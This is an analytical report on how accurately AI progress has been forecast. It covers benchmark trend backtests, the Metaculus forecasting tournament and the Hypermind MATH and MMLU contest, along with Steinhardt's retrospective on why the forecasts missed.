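So far, this method can be checked against one outcome. Extrapolating the old trend from early 2023 gives a 2.2-fold gain by late 2025, with a 68% band of 1.5 to 3.1 under the first set of assumptions. Epoch's newer series rose 2.5-fold over that period, which is inside the band, though it measures speed and price differently from the 2022 study.

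### Backtests on language models

Test scores need a different approach because they have a ceiling. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted S-curves relating scores to training compute, then used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute as those used for the fit. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, the prediction of the average score was off by 6 percentage points. Predictions for single tasks were off by 18 points on average, but were still better than chance. Scores on one task can jump or stall unexpectedly, and many of these surprises cancel in an average.

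If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so these errors correspond to forecasts roughly a year and a half ahead. But Owen's method requires knowing how much compute a model used, and companies increasingly keep this secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 selected models. Of the 27 without publicly released weights, 19 had no public compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

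Pimpale and colleagues (2025) showed that release dates can replace compute in forecasts of benchmark scores. They backtested six methods on 38 language models. The two best used a model's release date to predict its general ability, then used that ability to predict its score on a particular benchmark. The best method measured general ability by a weighted combination of benchmark scores. A close second used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

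They then published forecasts for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a command line. One set assumed a simple agent program, the other the best systems that developers could build around a model. The results are now known for SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs:

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best system, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
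| Simple agent, start of 2026 | 54% | 76.8% (February) |
| Best system passes 90% | March 2026 | by April 2026 |
| Simple agent passes 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |

Claude Opus 4.5 set the 80.9% record at its release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The same model scored 76.8% to lead a leaderboard on which every model gets only a command line and a basic loop, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). In April, insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that by 1 September three models had passed 96% with a simple agent, and the best had reached 97.0%.

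The forecasts for the best systems were good. They were six points too high at the start of 2026 and missed the date the systems would reach 90% by about a month. Human forecasters did no better on this benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecast for the end of 2025 as 88%.

The forecasts for simple agents were much too low. Pimpale and colleagues used a different agent program from those behind the later scores, but that is unlikely to explain why their predicted score was 23 points too low and their predicted date at least 16 months too late. They had expected the best systems to score 33 points higher than simple agents, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only four points higher in Anthropic's own test than on the leaderboard for simple agents. They had also warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method didn't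 account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

Ho and colleagues backtested their capability index by fitting a straight line to the best models released before September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and every later record in their data came from a reasoning model. The small error suggests that an index, like Owen's average score, is easier to predict than a single test. But this is only one backtest, and a small error in the index can be a large one in other units. By their conversion, a difference of 0.1 units on the index, about two months of progress, changes the time horizon by 45%.

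### When extrapolation fails

When a score has a ceiling, fitting an S-curve instead of a straight line doesn't always improve the forecast. On MATH, a straight line through the best scores of March 2021 and June 2022 reaches 90% in August 2023, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% reaches it a month earlier. Scores passed 90% in 2024, because progress slowed after June 2022.

Scores near zero contain too little information to extrapolate. Suppose the best system answers one of a test's 500 questions correctly one year and two the next. The odds of a correct answer have doubled, and if they keep doubling every year, the score will be 6% four years later. If the system had answered three questions correctly in the second year, the odds would have tripled, and the forecast would be 33%. A single lucky guess can therefore raise the forecast about fivefold. Ho and colleagues credit Owen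 with the general point that scores are especially hard to forecast before they start to rise steeply.

Whether a trend continues can depend on whether new training methods replace those that stop producing gains. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that a model's ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. Growth in ability can look exponential for years while new technologies take over from those that level off, but ability levels off once no new technology arrives. On this view, extending the exponential assumes that breakthroughs will continue.

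To show that a slowdown was plausible, Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models released up to November 2025. Growth on this curve was fastest on 6 June 2025 and slowed afterwards. The S-curve's squared error was less than a tenth of that of METR's exponential, but the comparison was biased toward the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the raw horizons, where the few longest ones dominate, whereas METR had fitted its curve to their logarithms.

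An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height on the date of fastest growth. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but this is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. Ge and colleagues presented the curve to show that the data then available could support opposite conclusions, not as a forecast. They were right, since the curve fitted the past closely but was badly wrong within a year.

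A trend can also change because the tasks used to measure it change. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's original task suite and on the one that replaced it in January 2026. On logarithmic scales, the slope of new horizons against old was 1.206 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), which means that a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite had 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. A seven-month doubling time on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new suite without any change in the models. Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, but some of the apparent acceleration in time horizons may come from the new tasks. METR (2026) also cautions that the population of tasks its suite represents is loosely defined, so reasonable people could extend it in different ways and get quite different trends.

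### How much of the past to use

If the true growth rate never changes, a forecaster should use all the data, because a longer record gives a better estimate. Farmer and Lafond found that as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 years to 16, forecast errors for technology costs shrank roughly as they would if growth rates were stable.

Extrapolating the long-run trend would have worked badly for time horizons. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had been doubling every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. The best public models actually reached 27 hours, which is what a forecaster would have predicted using the four-month doubling time that METR had tentatively estimated from 2024 data. But in March 2025 there was good reason to distrust that faster rate, because it was based on six data points.

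The capability index gives similarly divergent answers. Ho and colleagues found that its growth changed most sharply in April 2024. The table extends three growth rates by three years and uses their conversion formula to show what each would mean for time horizons:

| Data used | Index units a year | Gain in three years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 0.352 | 1.06 | 49-fold |
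| Whole record | 0.55 | 1.65 | 440-fold |
| After April 2024 | 0.689 | 2.07 | 2,050-fold |

The conversion is rough, but whatever its exact form, modest differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in the forecast.

Always switching to the most recent trend also causes errors, because random variation often looks like a change of pace. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which ability grew at a constant rate, and their method wrongly reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. The method reported an acceleration only if the growth rate at least doubled. In the real data, the growth rate rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of that threshold.

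A forecaster who cannot tell whether the growth rate has changed can give some probability to each trend, which produces a wider range than either trend alone. The usual confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes one line describes the whole record. For the index, the 95% interval around the overall growth rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which excludes both the rate before April 2024 and the rate after.

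## The Metaculus tournament on benchmarks, compute and papers

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. In the resulting tournament, which opened in December 2020, the same people forecast benchmark scores, computing power and arXiv paper counts, so their accuracy on the three can be compared. The forecasting company Hypermind ran the questions in parallel.

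Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $43,500 in prizes for accuracy and $6,500 for essays. Its 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. Entrants forecast numbers such as the best score on a benchmark, the combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers, or how many computer vision papers would appear between two dates. A fourth category covered economic indicators such as Alphabet's market value. Entrants had to answer every question to qualify, but the organisers planned to award the prizes before the long-range questions had answers, so Metaculus left those questions out of the tournament scores. This gave entrants little financial reason to think hard about them.

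By June 2023, 69 questions had clear answers, and Prieto analysed them for the funder. Of these, 32 were about benchmarks, 17 about paper counts, 10 about compute and 10 about the economy. Forecasting closed between four months and two years before each result, so the analysis provides no evidence about longer-range forecasts.

Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. Unlike the Community Prediction, it gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and makes the combined forecast more confident, as Tetlock's team did.

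### Testing for bias

Prieto first found the outcome percentile of each result, which is the share of the forecast's probability that was below the result. For example, one question was about the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The forecast's median was 58.9, and the actual result, 63.3, was at the 93rd percentile.

Prieto then reversed the percentiles for measures such as perplexity, where lower is better, so that a high percentile always means faster progress than expected. On the language benchmark One Billion Word, the perplexity record for January 2022 was 20.25, against a median forecast of 21.46. This was at the 8th percentile of the forecast, so Prieto counted it as the 92nd.

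The third step pooled all 69 percentiles and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether they were spread evenly between 0 and 100. The test compares the share of results at or below each percentile with the percentile itself. The largest gap in Prieto's data is about 13 points, because 12 of the 69 results (17%) were at or below the 4th percentile. With 69 questions, a gap must exceed about 16 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test found no bias overall.

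The categories looked quite different when Prieto separated them:

| Category | Questions | Average percentile | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 |

An unbiased forecaster's average would be close to 50. Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute and papers, and these errors largely cancelled out in the pooled data. The economic forecasts were also somewhat high, but their interval includes 50. In a regression comparing benchmarks with each of the other three categories, all three differences were significant (p < 0.01), though the intervals for benchmarks and economic indicators overlap by two points.

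Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and economic impact lag behind, but doubted that the data could support this. Most TOP500 machines run scientific simulations, and conference dates affect paper counts over a few months.

The averages are also less exact than they look. The data list the January 2022 result for the largest training run at the 12th percentile, although it fell between the forecast's 25th percentile and its median. A value of about 43 would fit better and would raise the compute average from 24 to 27. Three benchmark results are listed at the 0th percentile because they were at the bottom of the range the questions allowed, even though the forecasts had put a good deal of probability there. Counting half of that probability toward their percentiles would raise the benchmark average somewhat.

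Percentiles also don't show how large an error was. On Cityscapes, which tests whether a system can label every part of a street scene, the median forecast for June 2021 was 83.3 and the result was 84.3. That one-point miss put the result at the 96th percentile because the forecast range was so narrow. Most benchmark forecasts that were too low missed by less than 5%, while some forecasts of paper counts were more than 20% too high.

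### Underestimation faded over two years

Sorting the questions by the date they asked about changes the picture for benchmarks. These are the average percentiles:

| Date of result | Benchmarks | Paper counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 77 | 34 |
| January 2022 | 65 | 20 |
| February 2023 | 47 | 13 |

Metaculus forecasts were clearly too low for benchmark scores a few months ahead, but not for scores two years ahead. The seven benchmarks that appeared at all three dates show the same pattern, with averages of 80, 67 and 50, so it isn't due to different tests at different dates.

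Forecasters seem to have stayed too close to the existing record in the short run, and Prieto's notes on individual questions support this. For COCO in June 2021, forecasters expected almost no change, but a better system appeared about a month after the question closed. On PASCAL-Context, a similar image-labelling test, Prieto thought people had lowered their expectations as months passed without a new result, although the new record was unsurprising given the trend over several years. Forecasters allowed for more progress by the later dates, but on some tests that progress did not happen.

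The wording of the questions may explain part of the decline. Several questions for February 2023 excluded models trained on extra data, which ruled out some of the strongest systems. The paper counts don't have this problem, but their percentiles fell too. One would expect this if forecasters assumed too high a growth rate, because the error compounds.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The tournament's average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. A flat forecast scores zero. Prieto explained the score in terms of base-2 logarithms in a reply to a reader of the analysis. If the published figures use that base, a typical tournament forecast gave the outcome about 1.6 times the probability density that a flat forecast would, and a typical forecast across the whole site gave it about 4.5 times.

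A few questions had a large effect on the average. Two questions about graphics cards scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average would have been 0.93. Four benchmark questions scored above 5 because the forecasts concentrated their probability almost exactly on the result, which was apparently the existing record. The other 28 benchmark questions had an average score of 0.04, so those forecasts were hardly better overall than a flat guess.

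About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, said this is better than it sounds. Someone who knows the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice will beat a flat forecast over the eleven possible sums only two times in three, because 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are each less likely than one in eleven. Mühlbacher also considered the comparison with 2.17 unfair, because Metaculus questions don't usually close more than a year before their answers are known. In the tournament, 32 of the 69 questions did. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat.

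Prieto found no relationship between the log score and how far ahead forecasters were predicting, even after accounting for the category. But the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per day, or about ±0.7 per year. Predicting a year further ahead could therefore have erased the entire average advantage over a flat forecast without the study detecting it.

The number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100, made no visible difference either. Prieto thought that adding people to a crowd of 25 might not help much. It is also hard to separate the effect of crowd size from that of how far ahead people were forecasting, because the questions about early 2023 attracted 26 to 37 people and most of those about June 2021 attracted more than 50.

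Forecasters did better on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. They were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and they averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. On 23 yes/no questions they may have been too cautious. Prieto's best estimate implies that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, though good calibration is just within the range of uncertainty. They may have been better forecasters than the tournament's entrants, or their questions may have been easier.

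### The largest misses

The graphics card questions asked for the best price-performance on the market, measured in points on a graphics test per dollar. For January 2022, the median forecast was 68.8, with the middle half of the forecast between 63.7 and 73.8. The result was 23.2, about a third of the median. Prieto blamed a jump in prices, which came from supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. This temporary jump determined the results of these two questions, but it would barely have affected the trend in Epoch AI's 2022 study of graphics processors, which used list prices.

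The forecast for natural language processing was one of the worst among the paper counts. The median forecast for the year from January 2021 was 9,582 papers, and arXiv received 8,066. For computer vision, the forecast was 19,667 papers and the actual count was 17,249. According to Prieto, the forecasts were too high because Metaculus forecasters expected exponential growth to continue, but growth slowed after the surge of 2020.

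The largest error in percentage terms was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that was long difficult for AI systems. The median forecast for the best score by a model without built-in knowledge of the game, as of February 2023, was about 1.48 million points, 34 times the actual record of 43,791. Yet the forecast's log score of 5.34 was one of the highest in the tournament, because a large share of its probability was on no change. Another large share was on scores near the top of the range, and a median is a poor summary of a forecast with two separate peaks.

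In the published data, 14 results were below the forecast's 10th percentile and 24 were between the 10th and the 50th. These counts don't support Prieto's claim that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Still, results below the 10th percentile were about twice as common as they should have been, since a calibrated forecaster would have had only about seven.

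### The dispute over Metaculus's record on AI

Earlier analyses of Metaculus's AI forecasts had reached different conclusions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 64 resolved questions from outside the tournament and uses the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecast probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been only a 2.5% chance of so few happening.

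Dillon treated this as only weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress, partly because a general speed-up or slowdown in AI would affect many of the questions together. The forecasts on the 16 numerical questions showed no bias, with eight results on each side of the forecast. But they were clearly overconfident, because only two of the 16 results were inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. Both were numbers of papers, which Dillon thought were easier to predict by extending a trend. The tournament's forecasts of paper counts later turned out to be among its worst.

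In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) gave a harsher assessment. The Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.237 on yes/no questions about AI, which Grilo called close to random because answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The Metaculus Prediction did much better in the same category, at 0.168. Grilo added in the comments that Community Predictions made six months before a question resolved scored 0.240, although only 21 AI questions had been open that long.

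Metaculus (2023) replied in May with an analysis of all 152 resolved AI questions on its site, 64 yes/no and 88 numerical. It scored the numerical questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average Brier score across all yes/no questions of the form "will the result be at most x?" Lower is better for both scores.

| | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
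|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or a flat forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On this larger set, the Community Prediction clearly beat the simple baselines. Metaculus also argued that 0.207 is a respectable score if the questions were hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 for any p between about 30% and 70%. In simulations where the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

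This argument works better against the claim that the forecasters were badly calibrated than against the claim that they knew little. A forecaster can be calibrated by giving the base rate every time, so the base rate is a more demanding comparison than 50%. In Grilo's data 36.5% of the events happened, and a constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction's 0.237. In Dillon's data 27% happened, and a constant 27% would have scored 0.196, against the community's 0.203. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, since nobody knew these shares in advance, but it suggests that the crowd's yes/no forecasts on AI contained little information beyond a good guess at how often the events would happen. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168, which is better evidence of skill.

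The numerical forecasts did much better against their baseline. Metaculus resampled the questions and found that luck would produce such an advantage less than one time in a thousand. However, a flat forecast is easy to beat, and Metaculus didn't compare the forecasts with predictions of no change or a continuing trend. Metaculus was also evaluating its own product. When a reader asked for the data and code, Mühlbacher pointed to the site's public interface and offered to share the code, which was part of a larger unfinished project.

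The reply also reports that the Community Prediction slightly outperformed the Metaculus Prediction on numerical AI questions, on both the log score and CRPS. Mühlbacher explained that the crowd was already overconfident on some of these questions and that Metaculus's algorithm made its forecasts even more extreme. Prieto found an example in the tournament's question on One Billion Word for January 2022, where the Metaculus Prediction peaked very narrowly at the existing record and the Community Prediction was more spread out. Some of the low scores that Prieto reported may therefore be due to the algorithm rather than the forecasters.

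### How much 69 questions can show

The 69 questions covered only about 30 different quantities, because the organisers asked about most of them at two or three dates. The 32 benchmark questions covered 12 benchmarks and indices plus one Atari game, and the 17 questions on paper counts covered six research topics. The count of computer vision papers from February 2021 to February 2023 includes nearly everything in the count for the year from January 2021, so anyone who overestimated the one-year count was likely to overestimate the two-year count too.

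A single event could also affect several of the quantities being forecast. The tournament's two worst economic forecasts were for Alphabet's market value and the price of a technology share fund in February 2023, and the stock market slump of 2022 lowered both. The median forecast for Alphabet was $1.84 trillion, but the actual value was $1.05 trillion.

Correlated questions carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If n questions fall into groups of m, and any two results in a group have a correlation of ρ, the average is about as reliable as one from

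n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 69 questions in groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, this effective number is about 35. In groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, it is about 19.

For the bias test, one can treat each category as a single group. A calibrated forecaster's percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29, so the standard error of a category's average is 29 divided by the square root of the effective number. The 32 benchmark questions shrink to about eight if the correlation is 0.1 and to about three if it is 0.3. The table gives the distance of each category's average from 50 in standard errors, where a distance of about 2 is significant at the 5% level:

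| Category | Independent | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Economic indicators | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Compute | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Paper counts | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The evidence that Metaculus underestimated benchmarks disappears with a correlation of only 0.1. The evidence on paper counts is stronger, but it disappears at 0.3. The true correlation is unknown and can't be estimated from one tournament, because all the forecasts covered the same period. The overlapping paper counts and the shared jump in graphics card prices suggest that the correlation was well above zero.

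When Mühlbacher asked how real the benchmark bias was, Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress up to then. Prieto added that this might not continue, since forecasters had probably become more optimistic about progress after seeing the results. Given the table, 80% confidence that the forecasts were too low seems reasonable, though the errors were small on most tests.

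### Results since 2023

The forecasts for February 2023 closed in April 2021, about 19 months before ChatGPT. Nearly all the benchmarks tested image recognition or older language tasks, and none tested graduate-level science or long software projects. Prieto noted that most results arrived before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4, in a period that felt qualitatively different. The findings are therefore a weak guide to how a crowd would forecast today's general models. For 2025, Epoch AI found that forecasts were too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified.

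At least one of the tournament's longer-term questions has since been resolved. In January 2021, Metaculus asked what the best score would be in December 2024 on miniImageNet, a test in which a system must recognise a new kind of object from one example. The community's median forecast was 88.1%, with the middle half of its forecast between 86.6% and 89.8%. The result was 86.1%, the same record as in February 2023. Researchers may have lost interest in the test, in which case forecasters misjudged that interest as much as the ability of AI systems.

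Several more questions resolve in December 2026. The Metaculus estimate for the same image test is 90.5%. On WikiText-103, a language benchmark scored by perplexity, the record in the tournament's data was 14.8 in early 2023. The Metaculus forecast for the final date has a median of 9.1, with the middle half between 6.8 and 11.8. The question about the largest training run extends to the end of 2030.

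## Hypermind forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores

Most benchmark forecasts in the Metaculus tournament missed by only a few percent, but a smaller contest from the same period produced much larger errors. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Open Philanthropy also funded this contest, which ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes spread over the four years.

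Steinhardt's group had helped create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9% at the time. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) reports that the computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. The best score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, was just under 50%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 contains short videos in which people do simple things with objects, and the system has to name the action. In the adversarial version of CIFAR-10, the system has to classify small photographs after an opponent has slightly altered the pixels to make it fail.

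These were the forecasts and results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The crowd's forecasts were still closer on both tests than a forecast of no change, which would have been about 43 points too low on MATH and 18 points too low on MMLU.

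The MMLU forecast was out of date within four months. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, lists scores of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and 67.5% for its Chinchilla in March 2022.

### The Minerva result

The published record on MATH stayed at 6.9% almost until the deadline. Google then announced that its language model Minerva had scored 50.3%. Steinhardt dates the announcement to the day the forecasts resolved, while Planned Obsolescence dates it to the day before. If Google had waited two more days, the record at the deadline would still have been 6.9%, almost six points below the crowd's forecast. But the crowd would still have missed by a wide margin a year later, because its forecast for June 2023 was just 21%.

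Steinhardt attributes Minerva's score to several changes. Google took PaLM, a very large language model, and trained it further on arXiv papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas that were often removed from earlier collections of web text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It also attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. Wrong solutions tend to reach different answers, so the most common answer is usually right.

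"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that larger models scored only slightly higher, and said that substantial progress would require better algorithms if this continued. Better methods did matter a great deal, but they arrived in less than a year and a half.

### Small prizes and a restrictive interface

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had simply done a poor job. With 60 to 70 participants, $5,000 comes to about $20 per person for each yearly question. The prizes for the first year were even smaller, because the organisers reserved only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 for 2022, to cover six questions, including two about computing power. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions. It displayed the current record too, and one participant suspected that this lowered the forecasts of poorly informed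 participants.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had been more flexible. On MATH, he had not made his forecast as wide as Hypermind allowed, and he was about 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface.

Steinhardt also had a forecast that avoided these problems. He had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that accepted any distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%, a level Minerva reached in 2022. Lifland is a member of Samotsvety, so the two forecasts may not be independent. Still, they suggest that better pay and a better interface would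 not have prevented the MATH miss, although the interface may explain part of the MMLU miss.

Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contest's forecasters. When the contest began, he was surprised that they predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most machine learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These researchers had not registered any forecasts, so nobody can check how wrong they would have been.

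In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) attributes his misses to two mistakes. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew them to language models. He also gave too little weight to how often scores rise fast on new language benchmarks. For example, models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, an earlier collection of language tasks, in about a year and a half. Lifland finished 70th of 146 forecasters in the 2022 round, so a typical participant did about as badly.

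### Forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Metaculus opened questions on the three remaining dates, with the same rules as Hypermind's. Its MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), had 60 forecasters, and its MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), had 47. Steinhardt registered forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's exercise with his research group. He was also to judge any ambiguous MATH result, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

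For MATH, Steinhardt started from the past rate of progress, which he put at 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would have given 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a large early jump, so he assumed 60% of the past rate and got 71%. He then listed improvements that researchers could still make to Minerva and estimated that they would add 21 points, which also gave 71%. To estimate the chance of no significant progress, he counted six leading language model papers since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%, because papers specifically about mathematics could also raise the score. His final median was 73%, after a small adjustment towards the Metaculus forecast.

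For MMLU, he noticed that two existing models had complementary strengths. Chinchilla held the overall record, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model that combined the strengths of both would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points,

and reach 74.2%. Adding further progress brought his median to 82%.

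The table compares these medians with Hypermind's and with two simple baselines. The trend baseline adds a year of progress at the rates Steinhardt calculated, 2.9 points a month for MATH and 1.2 for MMLU.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight-line trend | 85.1% | 81.9% |
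| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better because its forecasters expected a little more progress on MMLU, where his error was larger.

On MMLU, Steinhardt's careful reasoning gave almost the same forecast as the straight line. It helped much more on MATH, where the straight line was 15 points too high. The main improvement came from assuming that progress would slow to 60% of its past rate. He sensibly based this slowdown on other benchmarks' histories, but the exact figure was a guess.

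Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable, and its range was narrower than Steinhardt's. But the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's range. Hypermind's median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that researchers could apparently have reached by combining the strengths of existing models. Steinhardt had pointed this out publicly four weeks before the question closed. One reader suggested that some of Hypermind's forecasts may have been left over from 2021, which would have lowered the median.

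### Whether the reasons were right

A forecaster can get the right number for the wrong reasons. Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could compare them with what happened. The record of 69.6% came from a paper in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 (trained it further for a specific task). The table shows Steinhardt's estimates, before and after the result, of how many percentage points each source of improvement contributed.

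| Source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among many solutions | 8 plausible, up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

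The second column adds up to 18, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. Steinhardt had identified most of the sources, but several of his estimates were wrong in ways that partly cancelled out. OpenAI had developed a better way to choose among solutions, which raised the score by about another 10 points, but this gain did not count because OpenAI had trained the method on data that the rules excluded. Steinhardt also hadn't considered that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respect. OpenAI fine-tuned its model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

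The figures for 2023 are themselves guesses, because OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained GPT-4. Steinhardt based the largest, 8 points for better reasoning, on the paper's report that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 on correct solutions the model had generated. The fine-tuning was meant to teach GPT-4 a tidier layout rather than to make it more accurate. Steinhardt inferred that accuracy had improved anyway, because a similar technique had raised scores on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

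Steinhardt correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter more for MMLU than work aimed at the test. GPT-4 set the record without chain-of-thought prompting or fine-tuning for the test, so its score came mostly from being a larger and better trained model.

### The 2024 and 2025 targets and the calculator rule

For the last two dates, published scores are minimum values for the record, because a record score cannot decrease. The table compares them with the crowd's forecasts from 2021 and the Metaculus medians from July 2022.

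| Target | Hypermind, 2021 | Metaculus, July 2022 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 83% | at least 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU, June 2024 | – | 88% | at least 90% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | – | 93% | at least 90% |

The 94.8% comes from a separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which asked for the best score by 1 January 2025. The crowd's last forecast was 95%, but this shows little foresight because OpenAI's o1 model had already scored about 95% in September 2024 (McAleese, 2024, *Stephen McAleese's Shortform*). When the contest began, Steinhardt thought 80% by about 2028 would fit the crowd's trend.

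The 2021 forecasts for MATH were therefore far too low at every date. The Metaculus forecasts made just after Minerva were much closer, though still too low by at least 7 points for MATH in 2025 and at least 2 points for MMLU in 2024. The other two Metaculus forecasts can't be graded from these minimum values. Metaculus closed both of its questions in June 2025 and had not resolved either that autumn. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

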